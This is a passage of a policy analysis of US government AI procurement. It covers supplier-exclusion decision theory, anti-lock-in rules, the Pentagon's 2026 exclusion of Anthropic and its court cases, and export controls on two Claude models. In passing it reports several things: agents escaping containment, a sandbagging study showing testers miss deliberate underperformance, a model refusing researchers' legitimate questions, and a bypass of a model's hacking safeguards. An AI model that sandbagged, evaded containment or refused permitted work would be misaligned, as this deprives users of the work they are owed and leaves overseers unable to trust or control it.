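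Their results apply only partly to decisions about suppliers. Officials can formally withdraw an exclusion in a day, but by then the buyer may have dismantled its connections to the supplier, and the supplier may have promised its capacity to others. Depending on one supplier is also partly irreversible, because the buyer's staff learn its tools and write software around them. The theory therefore supports keeping several suppliers at least as much as it supports delaying an exclusion. Also, a company that waits to build a factory usually loses only some profit, whereas a government that waits to exclude a dangerous supplier stays exposed to the danger.

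### Regret, and decisions without probabilities

Often nobody has a defensible figure for q. Regret offers a way to compare the choices without one. It is the difference between the result of the buyer's choice and that of the best choice in hindsight. Without a breakthrough, exclusion gains 3.2 units. With one, outright exclusion loses 36.8 and exclusion with a waiver loses 6.8. Keeping the supplier counts as 0 in both cases, which gives these regrets:

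| Choice | Regret without a breakthrough | Regret with a breakthrough | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the supplier | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Exclude outright | 0 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| Exclude, with a waiver | 0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Under the minimax-regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the buyer chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In this case, that means keeping the supplier. The waiver would be the better choice under this rule only if it recovered more than 84% of L.

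The rule does not depend on q because it compares only the worst case for each choice, however unlikely that case is. The buyer would therefore keep the supplier even if the chance of a breakthrough were one in a thousand, when exclusion would be worth almost 3.2 units on average. With only two choices and two possible outcomes, the rule gives the same answer as treating both outcomes as equally likely. Many critics reject it because a buyer nearly always knows something about the odds, even if only that a breakthrough by one company alone is less likely than not.

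The statistician Herman Chernoff raised another problem in 1954. An option the buyer rejects can change which of the other options it chooses. Suppose a rival offers a cheap exclusive contract that would be worth 12 units without a breakthrough and −40 with one. The contract's largest regret is 40, so the buyer rejects it. But the best possible result without a breakthrough is now 12, which raises the regret from keeping the supplier to 12 and the waiver's largest regret to 8.8. The buyer should now exclude the supplier with a waiver, although nothing about the supplier or the waiver has changed.

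Minimax regret is still useful as a warning. In the table, outright exclusion has by far the largest possible regret, which could be easy to miss in an average if someone had guessed q too low. But minimax regret shouldn't be the only basis for the decision when officials can give even a rough range for q.

Researchers who study decisions under deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the probabilities or on how the system works, take a less rigid approach. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) of the RAND Corporation used a computer to test policies on economic growth and pollution in a very large number of possible futures, looking for policies that did reasonably well in most of them. Every fixed policy failed badly in some futures. Policies that set a near-term goal and relaxed it if it became too expensive did better over the whole range.

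An exclusion with a waiver resembles these adjustable policies. A buyer could test it the same way, by calculating the result for every combination of, say, R from 4 to 12, q from 0 to 0.4 and L from 10 to 80, and seeing where each choice does badly. This shows which assumptions matter, but the buyer still has to choose the ranges and could leave out the future that matters most, as someone who considered only models on sale in March 2026 would have done.

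### The case for a second supplier

A second supplier works like insurance. If C is the cost of connecting and maintaining it, s the chance of losing the main supplier, k the months needed to connect a replacement and m the loss in each of those months, a second supplier pays when:

C < s·k·m

If s = 0.2, k = 6 and m = 3 (again only an illustration), the second supplier is worth up to 3.6 units. It is worth almost nothing to a buyer whose staff can switch suppliers in an afternoon, but it can be valuable to a military that needs months to approve new software.

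Suppliers, as well as buyers, can decide to end a contract. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to find targets, after thousands of employees protested. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts how the data company Palantir quickly took over the contract.

The American armed forces have long used second sourcing, in which two companies make the same weapon or part. In 1984 the US Air Force, unhappy with Pratt & Whitney's F100 fighter engine, split its orders between Pratt & Whitney and General Electric, giving General Electric about three quarters of the first year's engines. Pratt & Whitney then had to compete for work it used to get without competition.

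The F-35 fighter shows how hard it is to judge such a purchase in advance. Congress funded a second engine for it, but the Pentagon thought the money would be better spent elsewhere. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, estimated that the second engine needed another $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion. It calculated that savings of about 10% to 12% from competition would recover the money, and thought it reasonable to expect savings of that size. The Pentagon ended the programme in 2011, so nobody found out whether competition would have saved that much.

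Having two suppliers doesn't always lower prices. Anton and Yao (1992), in *Coordination in Split Award Auctions*, showed with a mathematical model that two companies can use their bids to settle on sharing an order at a high price, without any secret agreement. Competition can also disappear. Toh and Mullins argue that the government increasingly handed weapons development to private industry from the 1970s on because it expected competition to cut costs, but the industry shrank to a few dominant firms after the Cold War and costs did not fall.

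Using several suppliers costs less for AI than for aircraft engines. A second engine maker must build a production line before it delivers anything, while AI developers already sell their models and often charge by use. Rand Waldron, who runs Oracle's cloud business for governments, told Defense One that code generation, logistics and targeting probably won't all need the same model. He said the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers". Oracle profits from hosting many companies' models, but separate rankings for different kinds of work support his point. A second AI supplier can be useful every day, whereas a second engine maker mostly provides competition and a reserve.

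Using several suppliers still has running costs, because the buyer has to test each model, train staff and check that its own software works with every new version. Each supplier also gives spies and criminals another way in. If each of eight suppliers independently had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 15%. The total harm needn't grow as much, because a buyer can give each supplier only the data for its own tasks. But for the most sensitive work, two well-protected suppliers are probably better than eight.

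Having several suppliers helps less if they fail at the same time. If there is a 30% chance that whatever removes the main supplier also removes the second, the second is worth up to 2.5 units instead of 3.6. Simultaneous failures are plausible. According to an announcement by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before 24 August 2026. None of those disclosures led to a customer losing its supplier, but a similar failure could lead a government to suspend several developers at once, or the developers to pause together.

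Suppliers may also depend on the same third company. Toh and Mullins describe the Maven Smart System, which the military uses in many targeting operations. It includes language models from several companies, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the government. If the Pentagon replaces one model with another, it still depends on Palantir. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to run key parts of such systems, particularly the data, though they accept that this will be expensive at first. Their proposal would protect the government against its suppliers failing together better than another model contract would.

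### Federal rules against lock-in

A buyer is locked in when leaving a supplier costs so much that the buyer stays even though something better is available. Federal rules try to reduce switching costs before a contract starts. In its 2024 memo *M-24-18*, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to take steps against lock-in. The Trump administration replaced that memo in April 2025 but kept the aim.

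OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) currently requires agencies to include terms in AI contracts that keep switching suppliers affordable, such as knowledge transfer to the agency, data and models that the agency can move elsewhere, rights to code written under the contract, and clear prices. The memo applies to contracts from solicitations issued from the end of September 2025 onward, 180 days after it appeared, and to extensions of older contracts after that date.

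OMB also tells agencies to test the products offered, as far as practicable, before choosing one. Contracts must then let agencies check performance regularly, for example every quarter, and agencies that run their own evaluations must use data the vendor can't see. This helps agencies estimate p and d, because an agency that regularly tests several models on its own work can learn how often one supplier leads and by how much. It helps much less with q, since an agency can't test a model that a supplier hasn't offered.

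The memo doesn't apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI that forms part of a national security system, so it leaves out classified military networks, where changing suppliers is probably hardest. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 deals with some of these. It gave the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to update their purchasing so that they could quickly take on "the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors" (quoted by Basumallik and colleagues). Someone still has to decide which models are the most advanced.

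The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year in the department, so the rule may miss a powerful model that only a few specialists use. Companies release new frontier models several times a year, so by 2028 the Pentagon may have replaced some of the models it was supposed to assess.

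The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many other government agencies, has written a contract clause for language models. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026, before formal rulemaking, and covers new GSA solicitations, though contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists contractors' main duties. They must let the government export its data in open or standard formats, must not hinder its move to another service, and must give 30 days' written notice before a major change such as replacing the model.

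The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in March that an earlier draft would have required contractors to give the government both the old and new versions of a model for 30 days when a major version changed and 15 days when a minor one did. Legal 500 lists no such overlap in the final clause. If a model's maker withdraws it, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of finding out and make its best effort to provide the successor. An agency that can't run both versions side by side may notice too late that the new one is worse at the agency's work.

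Data is also only part of what ties a buyer to a supplier. At the end of a contract, the contractor must delete the government's data and anything it built specially for the government, including fine-tuned model weights, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. This protects secrets, but the agency may have to pay the next supplier for fine-tuning again, and it must rewrite prompts and retrain staff. Agencies that want to be able to switch therefore need to keep their own test tasks and fine-tuning examples, which would make the next model cheaper to adapt.

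### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply the idea of preserving choices to the regulation of AI as a whole. They assume that within ten years AI could change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what abilities it will have or how best to govern it. They think some government oversight is inevitable and that the institutions for it take years to build. So they want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later.

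Their measures include reporting requirements for developers, protection for employees who report dangers, tests of models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Several of these would also help a government decide about a supplier. Confidential reports on internal models, for instance, are among the few ways to learn about q.

The proposal is "radical" because it calls for governments to spend almost any amount of money, effort and political capital on keeping their options open. Its argument is that a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify a measure many times over, even if the measure had a 95% chance of being useless.

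This argument would justify nearly every measure with some chance of helping, and it doesn't show which ones to pay for first. Officials' time and political support are limited, even if money is not. Higher stakes don't always make information more valuable either. In the earlier example, if L were 4,000 instead of 40, the buyer would keep the supplier whether q was 0.02 or 0.30, so learning which value was correct would be worth nothing. Winter and Bullock could fairly reply that their proposal concerns many future decisions, including some nobody has thought of yet, and that institutions able to inform all of them are worth more than one test for one purchase.

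In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept much of the same reasoning but give criteria for choosing among measures to prepare the US for AI that automates AI research. A measure should have low costs or clear benefits even if the danger never appears, and should do little to slow the spread of existing AI. One recommendation is to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. A better-funded testing centre would be useful for purchasing, export controls and safety even if no developer ever automated its research.

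Their criteria also exclude new regulatory powers that someone is likely to misuse. Winter and Bullock's proposal needs this limit because a power that keeps the government's options open can make suppliers less willing to deal with the government. If companies fear that officials will use a flexible power to punish them in a dispute over terms, some may refuse government work or withhold their best models, leaving the government with fewer suppliers to choose from.

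## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

In March 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. At the time, Claude was the only frontier model known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a much stronger model that other parts of the government wanted to use. Two courts have since ruled in opposite ways on almost the same facts.

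### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

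Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, had looser rules than the commercial version. The Pentagon could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person deciding on each attack. Those two limits applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov, and Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk before the dispute.

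In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which left his negotiators little room for an exception.

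Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits on different grounds. He thought Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. That is a claim about capability, and a developer probably knows its own model's failures better than a customer does. He objected to mass surveillance because AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws, and a more reliable model would not remove that objection.

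The Pentagon didn't want a supplier to decide which lawful operations it could carry out. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the talks, said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. If his account is right, this was a serious practical problem, because a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's approval. But the limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or switch the model off. A commander who broke the terms in an emergency would therefore have risked a legal dispute but not lost access to the model, though the model itself might have refused.

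Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without the limits.

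Lin later pointed out that one of these threats implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is essential. The two views are partly compatible, because an untrustworthy supplier is most dangerous to a buyer that can't replace it. But a government that really expected sabotage would be unlikely to force the company it suspected to keep supplying its model.

### The designations of 3 March

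Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no legal basis for this ban.

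Michael set out formal reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo signed on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited the company's terms, its statements to the press, and a case in which an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, dated the day before, each invoking a different law. The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told contractors not to use them in work for the Pentagon.

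On the day the letters arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat two days earlier. Lin took the email as evidence that nobody really feared sabotage. It also suggests that the designation was partly meant to pressure Anthropic, and that Michael, at least, still wanted Claude if he could get it on the Pentagon's terms.

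### What officials knew in March and what they learned in April

On 3 March, officials had little public evidence that they were giving up much by excluding Anthropic. The leading models were close on general rankings, and Sanders and Schneier published their "virtual tie" argument the same day. The known difficulty was that Claude had no ready replacement on the classified networks, and the phase-out period shows that officials had considered this.

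Officials could not have known how good Anthropic's next model would be. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview only about a month before its announcement on 7 April, so when Hegseth signed the designations, the model was either very new or not yet in use inside the company. But GPT-4 and o1 had already shown that leading developers often have a better model for months before releasing it. Hegseth could have asked what Anthropic was about to finish, or set a date to review the decision. Instead, the letter that Lin examined made the exclusion immediate and permanent, with 30 days to appeal.

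By mid-April officials knew much more. Anthropic had briefed senior people at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos Preview. AISI had reported that the model could take over a simulated company network. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. According to news reports that Lin cites, the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use it, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using it.

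In May, Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and repair software vulnerabilities, and that the government as a whole was handling it, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In effect, the Pentagon's technology chief accepted an exception for the one domain in which Anthropic had a clear lead. This exception worked somewhat like the waiver that makes exclusion safer when nobody knows who will lead next, but officials were improvising it after the breakthrough.

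Anthropic also formally asked the Pentagon to reconsider, and on 4 June it told the appeals court that it had received the Pentagon's decision, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exclusion stayed in place. Ignorance of Mythos can explain the original decision in March but not the decision to keep the exclusion, because by then officials had two months of evidence about the model. Either they thought the separate arrangements for Mythos were good enough, or they cared more about the contract terms than about losing the capability.

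### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Michael blamed the Pentagon's difficulties on its reliance on one vendor, which the agreements with eight developers were meant to end. Officials say they have since moved nearly all systems to other models, and that they integrated a Gemini model within four days of its release.

These claims are plausible, though they come from people who want the replacement to look easy. Much of the work of connecting a model to classified systems is getting security approvals and links to the Pentagon's data, which a supplier has to do only once. Adding a newer model from the same supplier should take far less time. If the four-day figure applies to classified systems, the Pentagon can now switch models much faster than it could in March, and losing any one supplier would hurt it less.

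The four-day figure also measures only speed. A system can run on a new model and do its job worse than before, and officials have not published tests comparing the old and new versions. For routine work such as drafting and summarising, the loss of quality was probably small, because the leading models are close on most general tests. The loss could have been larger for systems that need to program or hack reliably for long stretches.

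The Air Force ordered the removal of Anthropic's products in July, but the order was suspended in August. Technical trouble could explain the suspension, as could legal caution, since both of Anthropic's lawsuits were still open. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. On 20 November, when CNBC asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", which seems to leave room for other uses.

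The Pentagon was right that relying on a single supplier was a mistake, and it is better protected now than it was in February. The dispute may have made the department move faster, but the benefit of having several suppliers is not a reason to exclude Anthropic. The department could have signed the same agreements and kept Claude alongside the new models for every job that the two limits did not affect.

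### The NSA and Mythos

The exclusion applies to the NSA because it is part of the Defense Department. The NSA also has the most obvious use of any agency for a model that excels at hacking. It has kept using Mythos experimentally, although parts of it lost access to Mythos 5 by late June. A former official called ending the experimental use "unilateral disarmament".

In spring this was a reasonable description. Mythos Preview scored well above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the hacking test ExploitBench, and the newer version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack more often. An agency that gave up Mythos in May would have had to use a clearly weaker tool against opponents who were improving too.

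The description fits less well now. According to OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6 Astra had saturated ExploitBench by September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's advantage in hacking seems to have lasted between a few weeks and five months, depending on which test one trusts.

The NSA, however, could still lack a replacement for Anthropic's models after rivals catch up, because its classified networks reportedly had too few new chips to run the rival models. If so, a rival model that does equally well in public tests is no substitute until the agency has machines that can run it. The agency could have known about this problem in March because it knew what chips it had, whereas it could not yet have known Mythos's abilities.

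### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Lin's court in San Francisco took the case about one designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The other designation went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The two laws define the risk differently:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
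| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage IT products, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate them |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

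Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Her ruling, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, rejected the "Orwellian notion" that an American company becomes a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. The D.C. Circuit, however, declined to suspend the second designation on 8 April, one day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the order, reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military gets its AI during a war. They left it to the Pentagon to judge what the military might lose without Claude.

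In August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code, but Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. By then the government had largely given up the claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon didn't trust the company, and Lin found that this distrust came mainly from Anthropic's public criticism. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing. She left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

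MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government quickly told the appeals court that Lin's ruling did not affect the second designation, because the two designations were separate actions under different laws. The D.C. Circuit agreed in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that section 3252 requires a bad motive, but found no such requirement in section 4713. In their view, Anthropic manipulates the product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, even if the company means well. The test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she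 thought section 4713 also required malice.

The majority relied on two incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Both look weaker in Lin's account. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The objection was a question that an unnamed executive asked a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

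Even so, the majority's worry about refusals has a technical basis. A model's training stays in its parameters, so the model can refuse a task even on a network that its developer can't reach. Government lawyers argued in July that the Pentagon cannot properly evaluate something so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" (Fortune, 2026). Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before use. Testing helps, but the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues showed how much testers can miss when they can't retrain a model. The Pentagon's tests could easily miss a rare or deliberate refusal.

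This argument applies to every supplier. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and the Pentagon can't see inside their models either. The refusal problem could justify excluding Anthropic only if Claude was more likely to refuse military work than its replacements. That might be true, since the other suppliers accepted "all lawful uses", but a contract clause doesn't change what a model does. Someone would have to run the models on the same military tasks and count refusals, and neither court relied on such a comparison.

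The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had acted against Anthropic's speech or its refusal to sign. The D.C. Circuit thought the refusal was enough, and the order of events partly supports that view. Hegseth tied the designation to the contract clause on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal. But Amodei had been arguing for these limits in essays and interviews since January, and Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons in his memo. Most likely, the refusal started the process and the public argument made the punishment harsher. If Anthropic had refused quietly, the Pentagon might only have declined to renew the contract.

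### Less restrictive alternatives

Section 3252 requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and Hegseth made the same finding under section 4713. One obvious alternative was for the Pentagon to end its own agreement, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. Another was to keep Claude for work that the two limits didn't affect.

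The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of the products of other contractors. The concern was valid, because Claude had become part of software that the Pentagon bought from other companies. Lin pointed out that Michael's memo didn't mention the problem and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with barred companies. She also found that Hegseth's letters to Congress lacked the discussion of alternatives that section 3252 requires. The risk assessment should have come from the undersecretary for intelligence, but came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

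At the hearing in May, the appeals judges asked both sides whether the Pentagon could have ended the relationship in a less intrusive way, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. In September the majority held that the Pentagon had adequately shown that it could not. The majority also treated the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic advance notice as harmless error. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analyses, warns that this sets a high bar for any supplier that challenges an exclusion on procedural grounds alone.

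The majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake. That may be the right approach for judges, who know less about military software than the Pentagon does, but it makes the ruling weak evidence that the Pentagon chose well. The duty to consider alternatives is most useful before the decision, because it makes officials ask whether a narrower exclusion, or one with planned exceptions, would remove most of the risk. The record that Lin reviewed seems to contain no written answer to that question.

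### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The worry is reasonable, since almost any software company builds limits into its products. The Pentagon could reply that it must still show a reasonable security concern and find that milder measures would not be enough. How much these requirements protect suppliers depends on how strictly judges check the Pentagon's findings, and the majority here did not check them very strictly.

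The administration opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for this prediction. It is compatible with FutureSearch's low odds of a formal removal by late May, because a rehearing alone would not lift the designation. No news outlet appears to have reported a decision on the petition by early December.

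Independent critics mostly side with Anthropic on the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that judges should defer to officials' expertise, but not when their stated reasons are a pretext. Lawfare found no apparent legal basis for Trump's order to the rest of the government. Former military leaders, 149 former judges and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

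The only outside brief for the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he accepts that courts can review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he says that a company can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is the best short statement of the Pentagon's case. The argument is a good reason to insist on the clause or buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop other contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work that the two limits do not affect.

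### What the exclusion cost Anthropic and its customers

The damage was widest in the first month. The Treasury, the State Department, the health department and others cut off Claude within days of Trump's announcement. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched from Claude to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and had to rebuild products for the Pentagon.

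Anthropic told Lin that the measures, if they stayed fully in force, could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Reuters and Al Jazeera, reports that in November the company still claimed to have lost billions in business. No court has confirmed that figure. Lin's injunction stopped the broadest measures after four weeks, so the full forecast was never tested.

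The exclusion didn't cripple the company. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Investors might have paid more without the dispute, but nobody can measure the difference.

The remaining ban is also narrower than its label suggests. It covers only work for the Pentagon, not for the whole federal government. A contractor can still use Claude for its own accounts or for commercial customers if it keeps that use separate from its Pentagon contracts. According to Mondaq, contractors have to act only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. By mid-October the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, a step Steptoe considers necessary to apply the ban broadly. The standard contract clause for such orders allows waivers, so the Pentagon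 has a legal way to set rules for exceptions like the one for Mythos.

### Control over use, and capability

Nearly every reason that officials gave for the exclusion concerned control over how Claude was used, not how capable it was. Hegseth demanded a clause, Michael objected to a company having a veto, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation because Anthropic might limit what Claude would do. At the May hearing, Katsas did worry that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those remarks concern reliability, which is partly a matter of capability, but the government had conceded that other companies' models were no more reliable.

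Capability mattered mainly when officials made exceptions. It explains why Hegseth considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, why the Pentagon kept using the model for months, why the White House invited Amodei back in April, and probably why the NSA has kept some access to Mythos. In June the administration also put export controls on two Anthropic models. Officials who cared only about control would have had no reason to do any of this.

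What the Pentagon gained from the exclusion therefore depends on what Anthropic's terms prevented. On CNBC in November, Michael said that Anthropic barred the Pentagon from using its software for "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". If so, the Pentagon was giving up a supplier it could hardly use for its main work, and the case for replacing it was strong. But Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions and had kept only the two on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's terms before that offer. By Lin's account, the Pentagon excluded the developer that would soon have the best hacking model in order to secure two uses, one of which the developer said its model could not yet perform reliably.

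## Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and buyers outside the United States

On 12 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence before any foreign person, in any country, could use Anthropic's two best models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released both three days earlier. It couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone. They began to return within three weeks, but buyers abroad now knew that an American official could end their access in one evening.

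### Eighteen days in June

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from doing hacking work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The administration also said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning.

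Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would comply but disagreed that a narrow flaw should lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Its older models stayed on sale.

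Officials and Anthropic's engineers then met almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list, and their foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic's foreign employees regained access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, and that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For four days, about 100 American organisations could use Mythos 5, while no customer could use Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

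Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. In return, the company promised to look for security risks in its models and fix them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company will also give officials earlier access to powerful new models, and staff and computing power to help test them. Mythos 5 came back more slowly, as Anthropic was still working with the government on which foreign partners could have it, although the controls had formally ended.

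Anthropic says the flaw was minor. It gave the same task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order did not deny a foreign military any capability that Amazon had shown in Fable 5. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but officials could easily check the results, and a company that wanted its product back would have been unwise to give the government false ones.

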